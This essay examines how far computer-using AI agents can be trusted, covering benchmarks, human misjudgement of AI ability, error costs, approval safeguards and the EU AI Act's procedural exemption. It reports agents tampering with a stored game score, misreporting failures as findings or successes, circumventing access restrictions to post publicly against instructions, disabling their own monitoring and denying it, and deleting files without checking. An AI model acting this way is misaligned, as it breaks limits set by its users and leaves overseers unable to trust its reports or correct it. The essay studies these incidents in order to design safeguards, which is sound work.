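Some people think agents can already use computers as well as people can. Leon Furze, who writes about AI in education, titled a September 2026 post "Computer Using AI is Solved". A Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼播客曝猛料*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he felt Astra had fully reached human level at operating a computer. Altman was promoting a product OpenAI hadn't yet released. But the claim is defensible for some kinds of work.

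In OS-Omni, leading models beat people on Linux but trailed them badly on iPhones. It may be fair to call short tasks in familiar desktop programs "solved", but not yet phone tasks or jobs that take an hour or more.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) takes the opposite view. The company is developing a separate model to handle mouse movements, so it has an interest in showing that current agents handle them badly. Its main argument is that agents avoid the interface. Asked to book a hotel suite in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 read the site's code, found the address the booking form submits to, and sent the reservation there directly. In a game-playing task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change the stored score instead of earning it.

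This seriously challenges the view that agents rarely fail at clicking. If agents bypassed most of the difficult controls, such as the date picker, the test would show few errors with them even if the agents couldn't use those controls.

How often this happened depends on the model. *OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these methods and the same share on the graphical interface. So the objection is strong for GPT-5.5 but much weaker for Opus 4.7, which used the graphical interface a great deal and still finished few tasks.

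Steelman Labs also calls larger general models a "dead end" for this kind of work, but that prediction already looks doubtful. Within months of the post, general models had become reliable at plain dragging, according to Lu and colleagues, and GPT-6 Astra had become much better at pointing. The company's claims about speed and feedback are better supported. An agent can't react to movement while it is thinking, and leading models still used feedback badly in Lu and colleagues' harder dragging tasks.

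A third view is that agents still have weaknesses, but different ones. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the gaps in AI's abilities are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched and built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, found no major factual errors. But the first version was dull, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model's explanation of the effect of a poem's rhythm also didn't take into account what Auden had written about it. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't identified any of them itself.

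These are one person's impressions, and the tasks were mostly code, research and writing, which are AI's strongest fields, so they don't show that agents have stopped making simple errors on graphical interfaces. But the inability to notice a poor result also appears in OSWorld 2.0, where agents didn't check their work. This inability matters for forecasting because it can spoil a task even when every click is right.

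### Ordinary work at a research group

Epoch AI has tested this more systematically, using its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over some tasks to AI. The AI failed all of them, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In October the group gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to a human colleague.

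The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The 65% score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier standards first.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why success on hard problems is a poor guide to ordinary work. While running a small pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The same model scored 97.6% on research-level mathematics and helped to prove a new result about the gaps between prime numbers. A junior researcher might well set the limit too low, but many would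 have wondered why so many answers were blank.

By then, Fable 5.1 could already produce an acceptable basic chart, usually on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round, including the two in the title, met the standard for an employee.

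This evidence comes from only a few tasks at one organisation, whose staff also judged the results, and many of the tasks depend more on judgement than on operating software. But it fits the findings on long computer jobs, where agents also do most of the work and then leave something wrong or unfinished.

### Rules for a forecaster

A forecast needs a fixed measure. "Agents will reach 70% on OSWorld 2.0 in 2027" could already be true or still be far off, depending on whether the 70% is the share of checkpoints passed or of jobs finished. A forecast should also name the version of the test, the harness and the step limit. The share of jobs finished is the better measure for someone who wants to hand over a whole job.

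The next step is to forecast each narrowly defined field separately. "Computer use" is too broad, as the gap between agents' results on Linux and on iPhones shows. The best starting point is recent models' record on the same kind of task in the same kind of program. Results in mathematics or coding should shift the forecast only a little, unless the agent can do the job by writing code.

Forecasters can also ask whether the bottleneck is trainable. Bout and colleagues showed that agents can be trained to set sliders, so a forecaster should expect that weakness to shrink once a developer works on it. Noticing that a chart is cluttered or that an experiment is broken is harder to score automatically, so progress there may be slower. Other bottlenecks are outside the model. If a website blocks automated visitors, as many did in ClawBench, a better model may get no further until the owner changes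 the rules.

Forecasters should expect sudden gains when an agent's last weak step improves. If a job has three weak steps, each with a 20% chance of success, and the agent does everything else perfectly, it finishes 0.8% of jobs. Perfecting one weak step raises this to 4%, perfecting a second raises it to 20%, and perfecting the third raises it to 100%. Each improvement multiplies the success rate by five, but a forecaster who counts only finished jobs would see two smaller gains followed by a much larger one.

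Jumps of this size do occur. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 20% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, though OpenAI had also changed two settings in the harness. Partial scores can give some warning because they rise while agents still complete few tasks. But they can't show how close a jump is, since the one checkpoint an agent keeps missing may be the hardest.

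Suppose a company wants to know whether agents will be able to file its expense claims by the end of 2027. Today's agent reads the receipts and fills in the form correctly, but it can't set the date range and doesn't notice when a receipt is missing. The company should expect the date range to stop being a problem fairly soon, because developers can train for it, and perhaps sooner if the form also accepts typed dates. It should be less confident that agents will learn to notice missing receipts. With each new model, the company could test the two steps separately, using about 20 short runs for each, to see whether one or both are still obstacles.

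## Deciding how far to trust an agent

Someone who already has an agent must decide which jobs to give it, often after watching only a few runs. Difficulty projection is misleading here too. It leads people to assume that an agent that struggles with a price slider can't reconcile accounts, or that an agent that can reconcile accounts doesn't need watching when it uses a slider.

### Why the inference works for people

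People who are bad at the easy parts of a job are usually bad at the hard parts too, so a manager can learn a lot about a clerk from one failure at an easy task. But an agent's skill at easy tasks may be nearly unrelated to its skill at hard ones.

Suppose an office has hired a clerk and bought an agent. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the office doesn't know which. The figures in this example are invented.

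| | Sets the slider | Reconciles the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong clerk | 98% | 80% |
| Weak clerk | 70% | 10% |
| Strong agent | 60% | 80% |
| Weak agent | 60% | 10% |

If the clerk fails to set the slider, the chance that the clerk is a strong one falls from 50% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%. The office should then lower its estimate of the chance that the clerk will reconcile the accounts from 45% to 0.06 × 80% + 0.94 × 10%, or about 14%.

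If the agent fails at the slider, the office learns nothing about which agent it has, because both possible agents fail at it 40% of the time, so the figure for the accounts stays at 45%. A manager who judges the agent as if it were a clerk would put the figure at 14% and might get rid of a good agent.

Success on the hard task leads to the opposite mistake, which is overestimating the agent on the easy one. A clerk who reconciles the accounts has an 89% chance of being strong, and should set the slider 95% of the time. An agent that reconciles them is just as likely to be strong, but sets the slider only 60% of the time.

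Real agents fall between these two cases. In UI-CUBE, for instance, both agents and people did worse on the complex tasks than on the simple ones. How hard people find a task is therefore some guide to whether an agent can do it, but a weaker one than a manager used to judging people would expect.

### What people infer from one answer

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people project difficulty in this way. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests and rated each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, answered 82% correctly, and people 67%. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every difficulty level, so a question's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

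Participants relied on how hard questions are for humans anyway. The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest questions and 65% of the hardest. Their average prediction, 80%, was almost exactly right, but they overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

Another 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and their predictions fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as those for ChatGPT. The gentler slope for ChatGPT may partly reflect a higher opinion of its mathematics, and not only a weaker tendency to project difficulty onto AI. Among the 222, the tenth who thought most highly of the other person gave predictions that fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT.

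Participants then predicted whether ChatGPT had solved a particular hard question, saw its result on a second question, and revised their prediction. A success on the second question raised expectations more if that question was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Raux (2023, *Human learning about AI performance*) had preregistered both hypotheses.

In this experiment, difficulty mattered more when people interpreted a success than when they interpreted a failure. The regression estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest questions raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference was only about five points. However, participants revised their predictions only for hard questions, so the results don't show how failing an easy question affects trust in other easy tasks.

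People also project their own choices onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### All or nothing

In Dreyfuss and Raux's simple model of projection, a person believes that success depends on an agent's overall ability and the task's difficulty. The person estimates a task's difficulty for AI as λ × (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) × (true AI difficulty), where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). At λ = 1, the person will use an AI for every kind of task or for none, because seeing it beat people at one kind convinces them that it has more ability and must beat people at the other kinds too.

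They tested this with two sets of mathematics questions. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. For each of 60 questions, participants chose either a person or the AI to answer it, then saw whether the answer was correct. They then decided who should answer ten more questions from each set. The success rates determine how many of those 20 questions would be answered correctly, on average, under each decision.

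| Decision | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI answers everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People answer the easy set, AI the hard set | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

A plainer presentation of the AI helped more participants choose the best division of work. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation, 55% chose the best division and 34% used the AI for everything. When the instructions called it a "black box", 73% chose the best division and 15% used it for everything.

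These figures come from only 117 people, whose instructions labelled the sets as grade-school and high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people without those labels, presenting the AI as a black box also made people less likely to use it for everything, but no more likely to choose the best division. People may need to know how two kinds of task differ before they can learn that an AI is good at only one of them.

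Rejecting the AI entirely would have lost 4.3 correct answers out of 20, compared with 1.2 for using it too widely. The balance would be different if mistakes on the easy questions did more harm. But rejection can also let a mistaken low opinion last indefinitely, because someone who stops using an AI sees no more of its results. Dreyfuss and Raux include this effect in their model.

### Giving up after a silly mistake

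Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, to see whether odd mistakes drive real users away. Dewey chose its replies from a set of answers that people had checked, so its typical error was to give a sound answer to the wrong question. For example, a parent who asked which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

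The 905 participants, all parents or expecting a child, each read three useful answers and two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for one group and strange ones for the other. Trust fell 75% more in the second group, and 39% of that group asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49% of the first group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the second group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the first (about 15) used the chatbot, so the evidence on actual use is weak.

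In an interview in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could use training to penalise the mistakes that damage trust most. That might keep people from abandoning a useful system. But it could also make the remaining mistakes look more sensible without making them rarer, and users might then catch fewer of them.

In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people look for targets with the help of an automated aid. People whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less than people whose aid erred only on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

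Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected the same result with generative AI but mostly didn't find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded.

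| Error rate participants saw | Average bid | Value of a try at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors lowered the bids by only six cents, while the value of a try (the success rate times $0.50) fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have had good reason to bid less than the demonstrations suggested. But that doesn't obviously explain why their bids differed so little between one error and five.

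Participants bid almost the same amount after errors on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) as after errors on hard ones ($0.25), and the difference could be chance. Easy errors did lower their general expectations of AI more than hard errors did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five easy errors also led to clearly lower bids than five hard ones, but Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis that needs repeating.

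The studies found that errors reduce reliance, and three of them found that strange errors or errors on easy tasks lower people's opinion of a system more than other errors do. They disagree on whether this larger drop in opinion changes what people do. One possible reason is that Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten results roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to see. A participant who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average bid unchanged. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one result before revising their prediction, so they had no pattern to learn.

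If that is the reason, people can cope with an odd pattern of ability once they have seen enough of it, but someone trying out a new agent usually hasn't. None of these experiments used an agent that operates websites or programs, so we still don't know how much seeing an agent mishandle a slider affects people's trust in it.

### Over-trusting after an impressive result

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) presents 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

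For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, they saw little connection between a question about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. Projection therefore seems to occur mainly between tasks that people see as related.

Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's minds. Similarly, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that when people supervised a technical system with an automated aid, the aid's failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did. Failures can change opinions more often even though, in the mathematics experiment, the difficulty of the question had a larger effect after a success.

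A model's correct answers could still mislead people about what else it would get right. In one case, a model correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match. This made people more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

A more capable model can therefore be riskier to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced calculus problem may give it basic ones too, and get more wrong answers than a user of the weaker model.

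Vafa and colleagues also looked for this effect in eight real models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a user would rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong, and worst when a user would rely only on answers that seemed at least 99% certain. This is weak evidence of over-trust, because the models' scores in the second case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and because the researchers estimated expectations with a statistical model of their participants' responses instead of observing people using each system.

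*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people expect too much. The study covered 2,691 people and short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected an AI chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier versions, using the chatbot took ten seconds longer than working alone, largely because people had to write or paste in a request.

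Using AI didn't correct the mistake. People assigned to use it on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started by working alone. They were also more likely to believe it was faster. An agent that needs a typed instruction and several seconds per click could easily give the same false impression of speed on short tasks.

People who expect too much of an agent at first may also give up on it later. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, perhaps because they expected it to be flawless. In the mathematics experiment, 43% of the predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%. Someone who starts with that expectation will be shocked by even a rare error.

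### Why faults are hard to find

Checking an agent's work may protect against both mistakes, but it takes time and skill. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) asked six people who used language models every day to examine three failed runs each by an agent that used GPT-4o. Participants had the task description, a screen recording and the agent's written plan.

Participants took between 867 and 973 seconds to find the faults, apparently for all three runs together, or about five minutes per run. Most of the faults were small but enough to make the task fail. The agent left out a filter, got stuck on a pop-up or never clicked the search button. On a travel site, it tried to add adults with the plus sign for children. Some causes remained uncertain even after careful viewing, and one participant couldn't tell whether the agent or the website was at fault.

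Participants then spent about as long again improving the agent's plan. Their changes raised the agent's success rate by only about five percentage points over its rate with a software-generated plan. One participant said doing the task by hand would have been quicker.

These people at least knew the runs had failed. An ordinary user often has only the agent's account of the run, and agents often report success after failing, as they did in Yin and colleagues' tests.

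Having another model check the result helps, but it isn't enough by itself. Liu, Sra and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge each run from its last three screenshots and the agent's answer. A person reviewed 45 of its verdicts and agreed with 78%. About 15% of the runs that GPT-4o passed were failures.

The time it takes to check an agent's work affects how reliable the agent must be to be worth using. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expense claim takes a clerk 12 minutes. Giving it to an agent takes one minute, checking the result takes two, and the clerk redoes any failed claim from the beginning. The average time per claim is then 3 + 12 × (1 − p) minutes, where p is the agent's success rate, so the agent saves time if p is above 25%. If the clerk also spends five minutes investigating each failure, p has to be above 47%.

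*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70–75%, below which an automated aid may be worse than none. That figure comes from aids that advise people, and the example shows why it can't be a general rule for agents. The calculation also assumes that the clerk catches every failure. Redoing a one-off job is usually better than investigating the failure. Investigating is worthwhile if the agent will repeat the job many times and the builder can use the findings.

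### A procedure for building trust

1. Divide the work into kinds of task, and judge each one separately.
2. After each run, inspect the end state and record whether it was right, along with the date, model and harness.
3. Decide what to hand over from the record for that kind of task, taking account of the harm an error could do.
4. Test again whenever the model or harness changes.

An office that handles expense claims might have this record after a month, again with invented figures.

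| Kind of task | Correct results | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Copying receipts into the form | 39 of 40 | The agent does it, and a clerk checks a sample |
| Setting the date range | 12 of 20 | A clerk sets it |
| Noticing a missing receipt | 5 of 20 | A clerk checks every claim |

The record keeps a single memorable run in proportion. If the agent enters a hotel's telephone number as the price of a room, the mistake looks absurd, but it counts as one failure and lowers its score for copying receipts from 39 of 40 to 39 of 41, or from about 98% to 95%. Similarly, finding a duplicate claim that the auditors missed would not change the agent's score for setting the date range, which is 12 of 20.

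To inspect the end state, the clerk should reopen the saved claim and compare it with the receipts. The clerk should check that the agent submitted the claim, entered the right dates and amounts, and didn't change any other claim. The agent's closing message can help locate a problem, but it shouldn't count as evidence of success. Neither should a final screenshot of a filled-in form, since the agent may never have saved it.

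An agent's record applies only to the model that produced it. When OpenAI tested models on difficult or impossible tasks without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the targets it had permission to act on in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model did better in that test, but a newer model can also do worse, as GPT-5.4 mini did on ComponentBench with the accessibility tree. Before switching models, an office can try the new one on a test copy of the system, using about 20 saved jobs of each kind with their correct results. The set should include jobs that the old model failed, because the new one may be able to take over work that a clerk still does.

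## Setting safeguards for tasks that look simple

Safeguards should depend on how much harm an error would do, not on how hard the task is for a person. Deleting one of two folders with similar names takes a person a few seconds, but deleting the wrong one could destroy a year of accounts. An office that sets safeguards by difficulty may review an agent's market research line by line but let it fill in forms unsupervised.

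### What routine errors cost

Suppose a company gives an agent this work every month. The figures are invented.

| | Routine forms | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number per month | 1,000 | 5 |
| Error rate | 2% | 20% |
| Loss per error | $200 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss per task | $4 | $200 |
| Expected loss per month | $4,000 | $1,000 |

The company loses four times as much on the forms as on the hard tasks, even though the agent makes errors on forms a tenth as often and each error costs a fifth as much. But checking a form is worth at most $4, compared with $200 for a hard task, so the forms need a cheap check, such as a program that rejects any check-out date earlier than the check-in date.

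The monthly average also doesn't show whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few months. If errors on different forms are independent, about 20 forms are wrong each month and the loss stays close to $4,000. If the agent has a 2% chance each month of misreading the date format and getting all 1,000 forms wrong, the expected loss is still $4,000, but a bad month costs $200,000. Checking the first few forms in each batch would catch a wrong date format but miss most of the scattered errors.

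### Whether simple requests need little oversight

An agent sometimes shouldn't carry out a request as worded, even when doing so would be easy. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 90 desktop tasks they had written.

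In a third of the tasks, the request sounds harmless but involves material that makes it risky. For example, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, but the file also contains private notes. Another third of the tasks are ambiguous. In one, a user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it and deleted every file. The remaining tasks are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

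On average, agents set out to do the undesired thing in 80.8% of tasks and finished it in 41.3%. When Shayegani and colleagues added instructions to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, the first figure fell to 65.2%. It fell to 61.4% when they also told the agent to pause and reflect before each step. The table compares the original instructions with the version that included reflection.

| Model | Set out to do it | Finished it | Set out, with reflection | Finished, with reflection |
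|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 88.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 77.7% | 12.1% |

Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Some of the attempts were harmless, such as scrolling endlessly through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago. The model that judged the runs was also slightly too strict. In a sample of 48, human reviewers disagreed with about one in eleven of its findings of blind goal-directedness.

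The study shows that a caution in the instructions is a weak safeguard, because some agents identified the danger and went ahead anyway. With the added instructions, o4-mini wrote that opening the confidential files to everyone was insecure and named a safer setting, but then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that a request to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe, but continued because the user had asked for it.

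Closing a pop-up is one of the simplest web tasks, but the harm depends on which button the agent presses. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a pop-up offering free bitcoin on imitations of popular websites, with a large green button that led to a fake site. In 112 tasks, GPT-4o clicked the button 97% of the time, GPT-OSS 98% and Qwen2.5-VL 87%. Some agents then continued the task on the fake site, including one that searched there for a laptop.

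The same agents usually coped with harmless pop-ups, so a tester who had tried only those would have missed the problem. But the click rates may overstate how easily a pop-up fools an agent. Kara and colleagues counted giving up at the start as the right response, which suggests the pop-up left agents few other ways to continue. All three models are also old, so their results don't show how often current models would click.

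OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which an internal model under evaluation was working on a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on a public website. Posting the results was an easy step, but nobody could fully undo it. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, other contestants had already seen it and used its method.

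### What a blocked agent does next

In 2025, agents that couldn't get past a trivial step often stopped. When Kara and colleagues replaced pages with a network error, agents on one set of website tasks took an average of 3.2 steps instead of 12.6. They often reported at once that the task was impossible, though refreshing the page might have been enough. Giving up this early is unhelpful but does little damage.

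Newer models are more persistent. The internal model that posted its results publicly spent about an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access before it could post them. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped at such restrictions and returned to the user. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and similar incidents.

Even the older models didn't always stop. In Shayegani and colleagues' impossible disk task, agents that failed in the graphical interface turned to powerful system commands, and some left the test computer, a disposable virtual machine, unable to start.

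An agent that can't operate the calendar on a web form may try a workaround. It might send the dates with a script that skips the site's checks, or switch to another site, as GLM-5 did when a bot check stopped its application for a flat. Other agents stop just before submitting, so an office has to plan for both workarounds and unsubmitted forms.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents on routine coding jobs weakened the systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring but read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch off security alerts. The other removed its monitor to make a program match an existing one, then told the user it hadn't.

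OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents pushing too hard to finish the job but not aiming to escape oversight, though it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, and hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

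An agent might remove an alert because it is overzealous or because it is avoiding being watched. The reason matters for training, since clearer instructions should help in the first case but might do little in the second. It matters less to the person setting safeguards, because the missing alert leaves the same gap. In either case, the agent's account should not have permission to change its own monitoring.

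These reports describe a handful of incidents but not how many jobs went well, so they can't show how often such incidents happen. The agents were also writing code, not struggling with a form. Still, the incidents show that expecting an agent to stop when it gets stuck is not a safeguard.

### Arguments from inability

The assumption that an agent too clumsy to fill in a form can't do serious harm is also common. This argument from inability is sound only while the harm requires a step that the agent keeps failing at, and that can change without anyone noticing.

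Suppose an agent misreads a request and tries to close the wrong customer's account. Closing an account takes five steps. The agent succeeds at each of the first four 95% of the time, but at the last, a "slide to confirm" bar, only 2% of the time. It therefore closes the wrong account in 0.95⁴ × 0.02, or 1.6%, of such attempts. If a new model or a keyboard shortcut in the harness raises the success rate on the last step to 95%, the figure rises to 77%. The agent misreads requests no more often than before, but the improvement has removed the safeguard that the slider provided.

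A person can also remove this safeguard. If the agent reports that it can't move the bar and a clerk moves it without first checking whose account it is, the wrong account closes in 81% of attempts. An office that has people take over the steps agents find hard should therefore have them review the task at each of those steps, particularly when the step makes the action final.

Shayegani and colleagues' results show that an agent can look well behaved because it is incapable. Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B did the least damage of the nine models, but they tried to do the undesired thing as often as most of the others. Qwen finished only a quarter of what it started, compared with about two-thirds for GPT-4.1. A tester who recorded only the damage would have ranked the two small models as the safest. It is better to record what an agent tried to do separately from what it managed to do, because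 the next model is likely to manage more.

The argument also leaves out harm that takes no skill. An agent that can't drag a slider may still be very good at typing commands, and a single command can delete a folder. Failing at a simple action can also cause harm. In the ComponentBench run described earlier, GPT-5 mini started a drag one row too high and assigned the role "Admin" instead of "Editor". On a real system, that mistake could have given someone control over every account.

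Anyone who relies on an agent's inability to do a task as a safeguard should test the agent with the most capable harness it might get, check that no other route leads to the same harm, and repeat both checks whenever the model or harness changes. Leading models went from struggling with plain dragging to almost always succeeding at it within months, so an annual review would be too slow.

### The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks

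Lawmakers also have to decide how much oversight a simple task needs. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those for uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions.

*Draft guidelines AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the conditions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or do a preparatory task for an assessment. Freshfields, another law firm, gives two examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into set categories.

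An agent that copies details from job applicants' CVs into a recruiter's database could therefore qualify. But the exemption has limits that matter for agents:

- A system that profiles people can't use it, and neither can one that materially influences the outcome, according to Burns Media's *EU AI Act Article 6 Annex III high risk*.
- It doesn't cover one part of a larger system, including an agentic one, if the parts together materially influence a decision about a person. Freshfields notes a narrow exception for components that are genuinely separable and purely procedural or preparatory.
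- Having a person in the loop doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) adds that the kind of human involvement may still help to show that the system's task is narrow.
- The provider must document its assessment before the system goes into use, and must register the system in an EU database.

If the CV agent also ranked the applicants, or passed its records to another agent that did, the recruiter probably couldn't rely on the exemption.

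As of December 2026, the rules behind the exemption had not yet taken effect. An amending law had postponed them, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates that law to 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

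The interpretation of the Act was also unsettled. The limits on agentic systems and human involvement come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). These guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

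There is a good case for the exemption, because without it a program that sorts applications into folders would face the same requirements as one that decides whom to hire. Meeting them costs money, and most European companies are small. Regulators would also have to spread their attention over thousands of minor tools. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies lighter registration on similar grounds of proportionality, but still lets national authorities request the provider's assessment.

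The original proposal would have dropped registration for exempted systems. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that two EU data protection bodies objected because the change would weaken accountability and public trust. The final law keeps registration but requires less detail, which seems a reasonable compromise, since a regulator can't request an assessment of a system it doesn't know about.

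The exemption depends on a task's role in a decision, not on how easy it is, so it doesn't rely on difficulty projection. But "narrow procedural task" is easily misread as "task that nobody gets wrong". Trained clerks rarely get such tasks wrong, but agents may. If the CV agent enters 2016 instead of 2026 as the end of someone's last job, a later filter for recent experience may reject the applicant, even though the agent didn't choose the filter. It is unclear whether that counts as materially influencing the outcome, and Burns Media points out that the draft guidelines offer examples on this point but no clear boundary. A careful provider would include the agent's measured error rate for each field in its documented assessment.

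An agent's legal risk class also can't replace an assessment of how much harm its mistakes could do. Booking hotels and tidying customer records are not Annex III uses, so an agent could make an expensive or irreversible mistake in either task without being high-risk under the Act.

### Choosing approvals and permissions

An office can start by grading each action on how much harm an error would do and how easily someone could reverse it, regardless of how hard people find the action.

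| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a list of hotels | One click undoes it | A record of the run |
| Saving a draft expense claim | A clerk can correct it before it goes in | Automatic checks, and a clerk reads a sample |
| Submitting the claim or making a refundable booking | Correcting it takes time or a small fee | A person approves the commit, perhaps only above a set amount |
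| Deleting records, posting publicly or buying something non-refundable | Nobody can fully undo it | A person approves every time, or the agent has no permission |

The commit is usually the best place for approval, because the earlier steps have no lasting effect and the approver can see the whole result at once. Monitoring is a weaker substitute. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* advises keeping human approval for consequential actions because the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. OpenAI also warns that an action may be complete before the monitoring notices it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action.

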